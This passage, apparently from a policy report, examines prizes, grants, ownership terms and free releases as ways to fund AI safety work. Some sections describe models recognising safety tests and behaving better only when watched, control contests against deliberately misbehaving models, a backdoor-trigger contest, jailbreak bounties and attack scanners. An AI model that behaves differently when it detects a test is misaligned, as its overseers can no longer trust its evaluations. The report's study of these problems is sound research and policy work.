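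The models in that study are now old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It covered 22 models from 2024 and 2025, though not all of them completed every test. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models quite differently. The smallest Llama model came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task a model completes. Incompetence may have helped it, because AgentHarm's score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. The same model came last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge's records, correctly identifying only 4% of the harmless cases.

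R-Judge asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say which were unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches everything, and its alarms are correct as often as unsafe records occur. If that share is $\pi$, it scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

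In R-Judge $\pi$ is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. If a sponsor had offered a prize for the first system to score above 0.65, this one-line program would have won it. Scoring safe and unsafe records separately and averaging the two scores would fix this particular problem, since the program would then get 0.5, the same as guessing.

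The new results support Ren and colleagues' main point but make it harder to give a test a permanent label. On R-Judge, models' averaged accuracy correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but their ability to recognise harmless records correlated at only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. They found what looked like a strong trade-off between two of the safety scores across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

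One way to stop contestants from winning with a bigger model is for the sponsor to give them all the same one. Contestants submit a method for making it safer, and the sponsor measures how the method changes the model's safety and capability. Contestants could still tune their methods to the test, which is one reason to use questions they have not seen.

### Models that recognise the test

Keeping test questions hidden does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models were not yet good at recognising tests. One SafeBench winner, a set of more than 13,000 questions that test models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, was meant to track this ability. By 2026 frontier models often recognised safety tests, and some mentioned this in their written reasoning.

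To see what this does to a prize, suppose a model breaks its rules in 20% of real jobs but in only 2% of jobs it takes for tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

Suppose a developer then trains the model further, and it learns to recognise every test. Its measured rate of rule-breaking falls by almost half, to 2%, but it still breaks its rules in 20% of real jobs. A sponsor who pays for lower measured rates would pay for this drop. This can happen without the developer intending any deception, because training that rewards good behaviour in tests also rewards telling tests apart from real work.

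A prize makes it harder to deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model is safe has some reason to distrust a suspiciously good result, but a contestant with $1 million at stake has much less. Sponsors could base awards on records of real use, if companies would share them. They could also reward tools such as monitors, whose own performance doesn't depend on whether the monitor detects a test. The monitored model may still behave differently in a test, so contestants would need to show that their monitor catches realistic bad behaviour.

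### Keeping quiet until the deadline

Contests can also slow the research they are meant to encourage. Delaney, who helped map companies' safety papers, raises the objection in the July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* that prizes discourage open science. A contestant who publishes a useful tool or a failed experiment before the deadline helps rivals win. Teams therefore withhold their results and repeat the same preliminary work, which is wasted effort for all but one of them.

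ARC's contest seems to have led to duplicated work, since many of the 197 proposals converged on the same few ideas. They might have converged even if contestants could have read each other's entries, because all the contestants had read the same report. But with that access, some of the first ten people to think of penalising sudden changes would probably have moved on to something else.

Delaney's remedy is to give smaller prizes along the way, for partial results and even for promising failures, on condition that the winners share them. Two of the contests did something like this. The Alignment Research Center judged 30 early proposals and awarded $70,000 to eight people a month before the final deadline. It also reserved the right to publish an idea, with credit to its author, and the objection that defeated it. Later entrants then had to overcome that objection too, which gave people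 a reason to submit early. The Inverse Scaling organisers gave four prizes after their first round, returned reviews and test results to everyone, and let contestants improve their entries for the second round.

The other two contests largely avoided the problem through their eligibility rules. Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had to post their work publicly, and SafeBench accepted tests that were already public. As a result, both paid for some work that might have appeared anyway. A sponsor who cares most about sharing should probably accept that, because paying for published work at least doesn't give anyone a reason to hide it.

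However, interim prizes take up judges' time and pay for ideas before anyone knows whether they will be useful. They work better for problems like ELK, where the next person can learn from a refuted proposal, than for contests to build a finished tool.

### Which problems suit a prize

Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed, when judges can verify a solution much more easily than contestants can find one, and when publicity is welcome. Researchers often know more about their own chances than they can prove in a grant application, and a prize lets them act on that knowledge. It can also bring prestige, which makes people work harder than the money alone would justify. He also sees an advantage for donors who work at AI companies, because some researchers who would hesitate to take grants from them might accept a prize with clear criteria and independent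 judges.

But he warns that the target may be badly specified, that a large prize can draw effort away from more important work, and that many researchers cannot afford to work for a year on the chance of being paid. He concedes in a footnote that the winning work might have happened anyway.

His preferences depend on how well a sponsor can specify in advance what it wants. He puts verification hardware first. This equipment would let outsiders check what a data centre's chips are doing, for example to confirm that a company or country is keeping an agreement not to train more powerful models. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has argued for altering data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A sponsor could set a maximum cost and a minimum speed for a verification device and then test whether it works.

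He doubts that anyone could describe a solution to alignment itself, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough for a technical prize. He considers a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that would pay out only if a varied panel of researchers agreed with great confidence that the problem was solved. But progress will probably come in many small steps, and he thinks one big prize at the end is not the best way to reward them. An annual award for the best paper would fit that better, though it would take a lot of expert time.

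He places AI control between the two. This research aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. Contestants might build a supervisor from a weak model, on a limited computing budget, and the sponsor would test whether it catches a stronger model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. This is a much better target than a general safety score because the sponsor knows what the strong model was trained to do and can count how often the supervisor misses it. The scoring would have to penalise false alarms, as R-Judge shows, because a supervisor that always raised the alarm would miss nothing. A supervisor that catches deliberately trained misbehaviour may still miss the kind that arises by itself.

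Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, offers some well-defined puzzles. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. They knew the answer beforehand and could check entries in minutes. Delaney worries that the field changes so quickly that a prize for a particular approach may be out of date within a year.

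The size of a prize may matter less than it seems. In a forum comment on the essay by OscarD (2026), a reader called Austin argued that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding contestants, making entry easier and giving quick feedback. He had not been impressed by some essay contests with large prizes, and thought modest ones had been good at discovering talent. The AI Alignment Prize is evidence for his view on prestige and the work involved. Whether money matters is less clear, since no alignment contest has yet offered enough to support a team for several years.

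### Paying later

Delaney thinks paying after the work is done could more than double what a donor's money achieves if the money earns very high returns in the meantime, as holders of AI company shares might expect. The sponsor could also wait until AI systems are good enough to help with judging.

One reader of the essay pointed out that waiting helps only if the sponsor expects a higher return than the researcher does. Suppose a sponsor can turn $1 million into $2 million in a year, and offers the $2 million as a prize instead of giving a $1 million grant now. If the researcher could also double her money in a year, the prize is worth $1 million to her today, and the sponsor has gained nothing. If she could earn only 5%, the prize is worth about $1.9 million to her. But a researcher who has to borrow to pay her rent may value it at less than the grant, even before allowing for the chance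 that she doesn't win.

A better reason to pay later is that judges learn more by waiting. If a sponsor had judged the inverse-scaling tasks after two more generations of models, it would have known which flaws lasted. A commenter on Delaney's essay proposes judging each year's work repeatedly. For each of ten years, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. A different jury would judge the same year's work again the next year, and so on until ten juries had judged it. The hundred awards would total $1 billion.

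Repeated judging has several advantages. Contestants can't study the tastes of a jury that won't be chosen for another eight years. Work that looked brilliant but led nowhere would stop earning money after one or two rounds, and a tool that was neglected at first could earn money later if everyone came to rely on it. Repeated judging would also remove the need to specify the target in advance, which is the main obstacle to a prize for alignment.

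But most of the reward comes too late to pay for the research. For a researcher who discounts future income at 20% a year, $100 million paid in equal instalments over the next ten years is worth about $42 million today. Her low chance of winning and the risk that the fund will no longer exist reduce that value further. Delaney recommends placing any prize with a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Investors could buy a share of a researcher's future winnings and pay her now, but they would have to predict the juries' decisions, which is hardly easier than deciding whom to give a grant. A hindsight prize would therefore work best as a supplement to grants, for people who already have a salary.

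### Promising to buy

Sponsors can also pay for results through an advance purchase commitment, in which they agree to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in sufficient quantity, if it meets a specification and customers want it. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers who joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return the donors topped up the price of the early doses to $7. Each company's share of the subsidy depended on how many doses a year it promised to supply.

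The strict specification required a vaccine to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious pneumococcal disease in the countries concerned, including three strains that the donors named. An independent committee checked this, and nobody was paid for a vaccine until countries requested it. By 2020 more than 150 million children had received one. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the patent buyouts described earlier, had helped develop the idea, and he and two colleagues estimated that the vaccines had saved about 700,000 lives.

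This is stronger evidence about supply than about invention. Pfizer and GSK already had suitable vaccines in late development in 2009, so the commitment mainly gave them a reason to build factories and serve poor countries sooner. Any estimate of the lives saved also depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the commitment.

Delaney suggests a similar commitment for verification hardware, with the sponsor promising to buy a certain number of devices. The comparison holds up fairly well, because the sponsor can count physical devices, and engineers can measure their cost and speed as objectively as a laboratory can identify strains of a bacterium. Resistance to tampering is harder to specify. A government that wants to train a forbidden model can study the device and look for a way around it, so the specification would have to say how skilled an attacker the device must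 withstand, and for how long. The sponsor would probably need to pay experts to attack each design before buying it.

A prize for a filter that blocks dangerous requests is harder to design. A sponsor might require that the filter block 99% of a hidden set of requests about nerve agents, wrongly refuse no more than one in 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions, and add little to a chatbot's running costs. A tester could check those numbers, but they would reflect only the attacks known on the day of the test, and attackers would have new ones within weeks. Spreading the payments over several years, and making each depend on a new test, would at least give the maker a reason to keep the filter up to date.

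Paying for use would also address the problem with DARPA's released tools, which few outsiders could run. The safety tool from the first section costs $25 million to build, is worth $4 million to its builder, and has 14 other possible users. If a sponsor promised a little over $1.5 million for each of them that adopted the tool free of charge, the builder would cover its costs. It would also have a strong reason to write clear instructions, since ten of those payments depend on small users who can't spend much on installation.

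But software makes such a promise easy to abuse. A vaccine dose costs money to produce and a nurse has to give it to a child, whereas a company can install a free filter in an afternoon, take a share of the payment to the filter's builder, and switch it off. The sponsor would have to check that users ran the tool on real requests, but AI companies have rarely let outsiders see that much.

No commitment of this kind would work for ELK. A sponsor could require that a reporter tell the truth when people have been fooled, but would have no adequate way to test a product against that requirement. The test would need cases where the AI knows something that no person can find out, along with the correct answers. The sponsor could stage a theft and hide the evidence from the judges, but ARC worries about situations too strange for anyone to stage.

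## Grants and their ownership terms: Britain's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI

A sponsor can pay people to look for a solution to ELK even though nobody can write a test for one. Grants pay for effort rather than results, so they suit work whose value nobody can measure, and researchers who can't live on savings while they compete for a prize. But the funder has to choose among applicants who know more than it does about their own chances of success, and then get honest effort from people it has already agreed to pay.

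The hope of another grant encourages honest effort only if the funder is likely to notice neglect. Suppose a researcher could neglect her project and save time worth $e$ to her, the funder would notice with probability $d$, and a future grant is worth $V$. She has a financial reason to do the work only if

$$dV > e$$

If the time is worth £50,000 and the next grant £200,000, the funder must catch neglect in more than a quarter of cases. Neglect is hard to detect in alignment research because a year of honest work may also produce nothing. Most researchers care about the work and their reputations, so the formula exaggerates the danger, but it helps explain why funders ask for so many progress reports.

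### How the Alignment Project chose its researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and gives away its evaluation software. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. Governments, charities and AI companies contribute to the project. Its funding had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million.

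Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, and more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. Each application described the problem, the planned results and the budget in at most 1,200 words. Reviewers asked whether the project was relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled one week for this review.

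About one application in eight made the shortlist. The 101 shortlisted teams then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a researcher from the institute, who was not on the panel that assessed the final versions. Sixty teams won funding. The coaching gave applicants with a good idea a chance to fix a weak plan, but only if they got through the first week of screening. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute warned career changers that it was less likely to approve people with no record of delivering work in the field.

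If each application took three working days, the 800 applicants spent about eleven person-years applying. A prize contest with 800 serious entrants would have taken far more of the losers' time, because they would have had to do the research as well as describe it.

The institute promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who don't expect another grant from the same funder have less to lose, which weakens their incentive to make an honest effort, though they may still want to impress other funders.

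### What the British contract requires

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's standard contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, governs the projects that the department funds, but other funders in the coalition can set their own terms.

Under DSIT's contract, the recipient owns what it produces. The government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use, publish and sell the results, and to let others do so, "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The recipient may spend grant money on publication but doesn't have to publish or release anything, so it could patent a safety tool or keep the code private.

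The contract therefore allows wide access but does not guarantee it. If a grantee patented the safety tool in the worked example, the ten small users would go without it unless an official chose to sub-license it to them. The government's licence also excludes software that the recipient already owned, so a new tool built on that software might be useless to anyone but the recipient.

A start-up might instead worry that the licence covers too much. The contract defines the licensed material as everything the recipient produces during the grant period, but a separate definition treats unrelated work from the same period as the recipient's background property. A court would probably read the two together and exclude unrelated work from the licence. A company with a single valuable product would want the contract to state that exclusion explicitly, but DSIT does not negotiate the terms, according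 to UK AISI's *How to apply*.

When applicants asked whether they could publish or sell their results, UK AISI said this would probably depend on the case and the funder. The standard contract has no procedure for dangerous findings. A recipient that discovers a new way around a model's safeguards can keep it private, but the government can publish the same material under its licence without asking. Officials would presumably be careful, but a better contract would require publication by default and name someone to decide on exceptions and review them after a fixed period.

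The contract deals with effort in more detail. Recipients must report every month, and DSIT can stop paying or demand its money back if it considers progress unsatisfactory. For seven years afterwards, it can inspect how they spent the grant. Recipients cannot change the project without permission, even if their first experiment fails and they want to try something else.

DSIT also pays monthly in arrears. A recipient claims each month's costs around the middle of the next month, and DSIT has 30 days to pay after approving the claim. A team that spends £40,000 a month could therefore spend £100,000 before the first payment arrives. A university can cover that, but a small non-profit may not be able to, and helping people without savings is one of the main reasons to use grants. UK AISI would consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases.

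Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) describes a lighter method. The charity, which also contributes to the Alignment Project, can make a gift with a simple letter instead of a contract. It funds long projects one year at a time and expects to continue if the work goes well. This method relies on researchers wanting the next year's money, so it works only if the funder can recognise good progress.

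### Three sets of terms in Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The original aim was to let people use a powerful AI system without trusting it. For example, the AI might design software to control a power grid and supply a mathematical proof that, in a formal model of the grid, the software never exceeds certain limits. A much simpler program would check the proof. People would then need to trust only the checker, the model of the grid and the choice of limits.

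ARIA set different ownership terms for different parts of the programme.

| Part of the programme | Money offered | Who could apply | Terms for the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, August 2024 | £5.4 million for about ten teams | Individuals, non-profits and companies of any size | Teams keep them as private property |
| Software tools, February 2025 | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Universities, non-profits and companies | Open release |
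| Machine learning, June 2025 | £18 million for one organisation | A British non-profit, new or existing | Applicants propose their own |

ARIA's February 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), requires teams to release their work openly. They must publish documents under a licence that requires only credit to the author, and offer software under both the MIT and Apache 2 open-source licences so that users can choose either. Teams that patent anything must also promise not to use the patent aggressively. The call sets no deadline for publication.

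ARIA's main reason for open release was trust. It hoped that governments and companies around the world would eventually use the tools to check whether AI systems met international rules. A country is unlikely to accept a proof from a checker it can't inspect, so open release is worth more for these tools than for most software.

For the applications, ARIA let each team keep its models and control software, and asked only for a non-commercial licence to use the team's data in research for the rest of the programme. An energy company that supplies details of its network may have good reasons not to publish them. Companies are also more likely to pay to turn a prototype into a product if rivals can't copy it.

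ARIA expected the machine-learning work to produce capabilities that would be dangerous if leaked, so it required a secure environment and set no ownership rules. It asked applicants how they would choose between patents, secrecy and open release, and how they would stop a later spin-off or exclusive licence from diverting the technology from its public mission. Companies and universities could take part only through a separate non-profit, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its governance and security standards. The winner also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources.

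ARIA never made that award. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the cancellation to a "strategic pivot". In May 2026 the agency published a revised plan that concentrates on open-source tools for mathematical proof and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA presents this as a response to rapid progress in AI. It had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, but anyone else who applied had to write a proposal of up to 50 pages unpaid. Still, cancelling before the award cost much less than spending £18 million on a plan the agency no longer believed in.

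ARIA can also stop a project partway through. It reviews the software teams 12 months into contracts that last 27 or 30 months. In the worked example, a $25 million grant for the more expensive safety tool has an even chance of success and an average benefit of $30 million, for an average gain of $5 million. If a first stage costing $10 million reveals whether the attempt will fail, the funder pays the remaining $15 million only half the time. Its average cost falls to $17.5 million and its average gain rises to $12.5 million. The gain is smaller if the review is unreliable, because the funder will continue some failures and cancel some successes.

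The new cybersecurity work is easier to review than most alignment research. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million in funding, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams that build critical software and prove it secure. A computer can check the proofs, and a separate team attacks the software to look for dangers the proofs left out. Teams work in eight-week cycles, so ARIA should find out quickly if one is making little progress.

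### The American default

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small firms keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983. The recipient must report the invention, decide whether it wants the patent and, if so, apply for it. The government keeps a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. A university that keeps a patent must share the royalties with the inventor and spend the rest on research or education.

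Supporters of the law argued that companies would not pay to develop a discovery that anyone could copy. They pointed out that the government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg later noted that many of these patents came from defence contractors that could have kept them but didn't want to, so the low figure is weak evidence about the inventions of university scientists. The argument is also weaker for a safety filter than for a drug, because a drug needs years of expensive trials after its discovery, while a working filter may need only good instructions and maintenance.

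The American licence gives other researchers less access than the British one could. It covers only work for the US government, so a university could still charge an independent testing group for using a method that taxpayers funded. DSIT's licence would let officials pass the method to that group if the group was working on another project that DSIT wanted to support.

An American agency can claim the patents itself in exceptional circumstances. It can also use march-in rights to force an owner to license an invention if the owner isn't putting it to use or if public health or safety requires it. No agency used these rights in the law's first 40 years, so a developer should not count on them to get a safety tool that its owner refuses to share, even though they look well suited to that case.

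Bayh-Dole covers inventions, not the copyright in code or test questions. US federal grant rules generally let the recipient own that copyright too, subject to a government licence. An agency that wants everyone to have a safety tool has to write an open-release rule into the grant, as ARIA did.

### OpenAI's Fast Grants

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were an early attempt by an AI company to pay outsiders for alignment research. In December 2023, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the company offered $10 million for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, later reported that OpenAI had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications. Nearly all the money went to universities and graduate students.

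Leike and Sutskever, who were best placed to judge the results, left OpenAI in May 2024, when most of the projects had barely begun, and the company disbanded their team. OpenAI is not known to have held a second round or published an evaluation of the first.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to the Alignment Project and left the choice of researchers to UK AISI. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as promising that its money would not influence the selection. This arrangement is better for researchers whose findings might embarrass OpenAI, but the fund is not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total and can decide not to give again.

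### Whether open release deters companies

There appears to be no published evidence on whether open-release terms discourage companies from applying for AI safety grants. UK AISI has not published how many of its 800 applications came from companies. An earlier scheme drew more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits, but UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* does not break them down by type of applicant.

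The Alignment Project would be a poor test in any case. DSIT's grants pay only for non-commercial research, and they don't require open release. Companies could instead take venture capital, giving an investor a share of the business. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post, mentioned sums from $100,000 to $2 million. A company might have chosen this route for the larger sum, the chance to sell its product or the freedom to keep its code.

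ARIA's records don't settle the question either. Most of the teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* as developing the mathematical theory under its open terms came from universities, but few companies do that kind of mathematics under any terms. ARIA let the applications teams keep their results, which suggests that it expected companies to care about ownership, but this doesn't show how many companies would have stayed away otherwise.

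The closest evidence comes from Norway, where a 2003 reform gave universities about two-thirds of the rights to inventions that professors had previously owned outright. Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, found that university researchers then founded about half as many companies and obtained about half as many patents. An open-release rule goes further by removing the right to exclude others, so it may well discourage academics who hope to start a business. But Hvide and Jones measured commercial activity, so their results don't cover safety tools that researchers publish for free.

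The effect probably depends on how a company makes its money. A software contractor whose costs ARIA covers loses little by releasing code it was never going to sell, but a start-up whose only asset is a new monitoring tool might lose most of its value by releasing it.

A funder could measure the cost of requiring open release by asking companies for two prices for the same project, one with open release and one without. Suppose a company wants £1 million if it can keep the tool private and £1.3 million if it must release it. Openness then costs £300,000, and the funder should pay if it expects the wider use to be worth more than that. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate the difference, but a weaker one if they had to compete with other bidders.

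## Safety tools released free by companies and governments

A company that wants an extra £300,000 to release a tool openly expects to lose money by releasing it. But since 2024, several companies and the British government have given away safety tools when no prize or grant required them to. Most kept something back, and what they kept helps explain why they gave away the rest.

### Mozilla's free scanner and paid early warnings

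Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has an AI security team called 0DIN that pays outside researchers for new ways to manipulate AI models. In March 2026 it released the 0DIN Scanner, a program that runs scripted attacks of this kind, called probes, against a company's chatbot and reports how many succeed.

Much of the scanner comes from garak, an open-source tool that Leon Derczynski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA built for the same purpose. 0DIN credits them with the groundwork and says its additions include a graphical interface, scheduled scans and fuller reports. It chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, because corporate lawyers are comfortable with it.

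The free version has 179 community probes covering 35 kinds of weakness, plus six probes from the bounty programme, according to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. The free software has no locked features, according to 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*, so customers of the paid edition are paying for Mozilla to run it and for information, in the form of nearly 500 more probes for attacks that are not yet public.

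The bounty rules give 0DIN a period to sell that information. A researcher submits an attack, and 0DIN tries to check it within two weeks. If it qualifies, the reward is up to $15,000, and the researcher has to keep the attack secret until 0DIN publishes it. 0DIN publishes the details of a flaw in a model once it decides that mainstream models are no longer seriously affected. If the flaw is in an application built on a model, the maker can have up to 120 days to fix it before publication. In the meantime, paying customers can test their own systems against the attack.

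0DIN avoids the problem Arrow identified with selling information by selling it early, as Celera did with its gene data. This resembles a very short patent that expires once the big developers have fixed the flaw.

Selling early access can fund a free tool. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team buys 200 attacks a year at an average of $2,500 each and spends $1 million on staff. Fifty customers paying $30,000 a year would cover the $1.5 million total, and everyone else would get the same probes free a few months later. If the team published every attack at once, customers would have little reason to pay, and the team would soon have no new attacks to publish. Mozilla has not said in its announcements how much the paid edition earns, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers 0DIN's costs.

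0DIN decides when to publish flaws in models, and it has a reason to hold them back because each publication takes away some of its paying customers' advantage. At launch, only six of the 185 free probes came from bounties, though 0DIN promised 19 more findings the next day. Free users also get most attacks after the largest developers have dealt with them, but the probes are still useful to a company with an older or smaller model that nobody has fixed.

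0DIN sells written material in the same way. Free users of its subscription service can see the list of findings and download some probes, but only paid plans include the sample prompts and the models' responses. Charging for this material also helps protect the public, but only if 0DIN checks who its customers are. Working attacks can be used to cause harm as well as to test defenses, and paying customers are easier to identify than anonymous downloaders.

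### Inspect, Petri and OpenAI's classifier

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, runs any code the model writes in an isolated environment, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. It has an MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. More than 240 people had contributed to it by the time UK AISI published *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a 2026 guide to the institute's methods. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

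Inspect has the best-documented outside users of any tool here. METR, a non-profit evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect, Apollo Research replaced its own software with it, and other governments use it. UK AISI releases the surrounding infrastructure only "where we can" and keeps some evaluations secret.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model, the auditor, to test another. The auditor receives a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants praise for a reckless plan, and plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test. A third model then scores the conversation for flattery, deception and other behaviour. Petri comes with more than 170 situation descriptions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Petri is built on Inspect, and Anthropic's original version has an MIT licence.

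Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a joint project with OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder created Inspect.

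Petri is free, but outsiders who use it are still at some disadvantage to the developer of the model they are testing. One add-on makes tests more realistic, and so harder for the model to detect, by using the model's real hidden instructions and the software that normally surrounds it. Outsiders can use the add-on fully only if the developer discloses both. A complete run also takes hours and a noticeable amount of paid model use, and Meridian Labs warns that AI companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests.

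OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a classifier, a model that sorts messages into allowed and forbidden. Older classifiers learn one set of rules in training, but this one reads the rules each time it is used, so a gaming site can write its own policy on cheating and change it the next day. OpenAI first built this approach for internal use and developed the public version with the chat service Discord, the company SafetyKit and a non-profit called ROOST, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Anyone can download the model's parameters, but OpenAI has not released the training data.

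OpenAI released its classifier *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* under an Apache 2.0 licence and advertises it as free of "patent risk". The licence is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's general patent pledge. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to a work gives its users a permanent licence to any of their patents that the contribution infringes. Users lose this patent licence if they sue someone for patent infringement over the work, but not if they criticise OpenAI or compete with it.

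ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. It maintains tools that help websites deal with abuse. Discord donated one of them, Osprey, which applies a site's rules to events as they happen. Bluesky and Matrix use it, and it handles more than 50 million events a day, according to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*.

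A company called Cove developed ROOST's other main tool, Coop, as proprietary software. ROOST then acquired the rights and released the code for everybody to use, as it explains in its plans. This is close to the patent buyouts that Kremer proposed, but without the auction.

| Tool | Licence | Who maintains it | Known outside users | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN Scanner | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla | None named | Nearly 500 probes for unpublished attacks |
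| Inspect | MIT | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | METR, Apollo Research, other governments | Some infrastructure and some evaluations |
| Petri | MIT (original version) | Meridian Labs and UK AISI | UK AISI, a joint project with OpenAI | Developers' hidden instructions and surrounding software |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI, with ROOST's help on guidance | Discord and SafetyKit took part in development | Training data |
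| Constitutional classifiers | None | Anthropic | None | The working system |

The last row lists a safety tool that its owner described in public but did not release. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block dangerous requests to Claude, including requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the current version works. A check that uses very little compute reads Claude's internal signals during every conversation. If it detects something suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines both the question and the answer.

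The first version raised Claude's running costs by 23.7%. The new one adds about 1% and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked across many dangerous topics.

There is no known public release of the classifiers, their code or their training data. A rival can copy the design, which is probably the most valuable part, but has to train its own classifiers. Even with a full release, it would have to do some of that training, because the first check uses signals specific to Claude. A small developer that cannot afford the training has no working version to use.

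Anthropic has a good safety reason to keep the system private. An attacker with a copy could try millions of disguised requests on their own computer until one got through, and Anthropic would never see the failed attempts. Secrecy also preserves a commercial advantage, though no public evidence shows how much this influenced the decision. Anthropic can release Petri openly because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent.

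### Free software that sells chips

In September 2026 NVIDIA released OpenShell, which keeps AI agents within limits their owner sets. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and can reach the outside only through a supervisor program. The supervisor checks each request against the owner's rules, which might let the agent read a database but not change it.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell in 12 sessions totaling nine hours, in which AI agents tried to get permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. OpenShell rejected the resulting rule before it took effect. The result is encouraging, but nine hours of testing by the company that makes OpenShell cannot show how it will perform against patient attackers.

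OpenShell is free under Apache 2.0, and developers can adapt it to computers with Arm or Intel processors. The second part of the platform, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware that it cannot reach, and can cut the agent off within milliseconds. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry needs NVIDIA equipment. A customer who starts with the free software and wants stronger protection therefore has a reason to buy from NVIDIA.

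Economists call two products complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper or better. NVIDIA would gain even if nobody bought hardware for Sentry, because companies that trust AI agents will use more of them and need more chips. NVIDIA (2026) makes nearly this argument when it compares OpenShell to the browser sandbox, which made the web safe enough for online shopping to grow.

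In the worked example, a developer that gained only $4 million from the safety tool would not spend $12 million to build it. A chipmaker whose profits rose by $15 million because of the tool would build it and give it to all 15 users, since charging a fee would slow its chip sales. Increasing sales of another product may be the most dependable commercial reason for free release, but it applies only to tools that help sell something, which would exclude a test showing that agents are too dangerous to use.

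More than 100 organisations are working with NVIDIA's open agent safety platform. AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI are not among them, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* attributes their absence to competition with NVIDIA in AI chips. The companies haven't confirmed this explanation. If it is right, a free tool can still spread slowly when rivals expect its owner to profit from it.

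### The campaign for open-weight models

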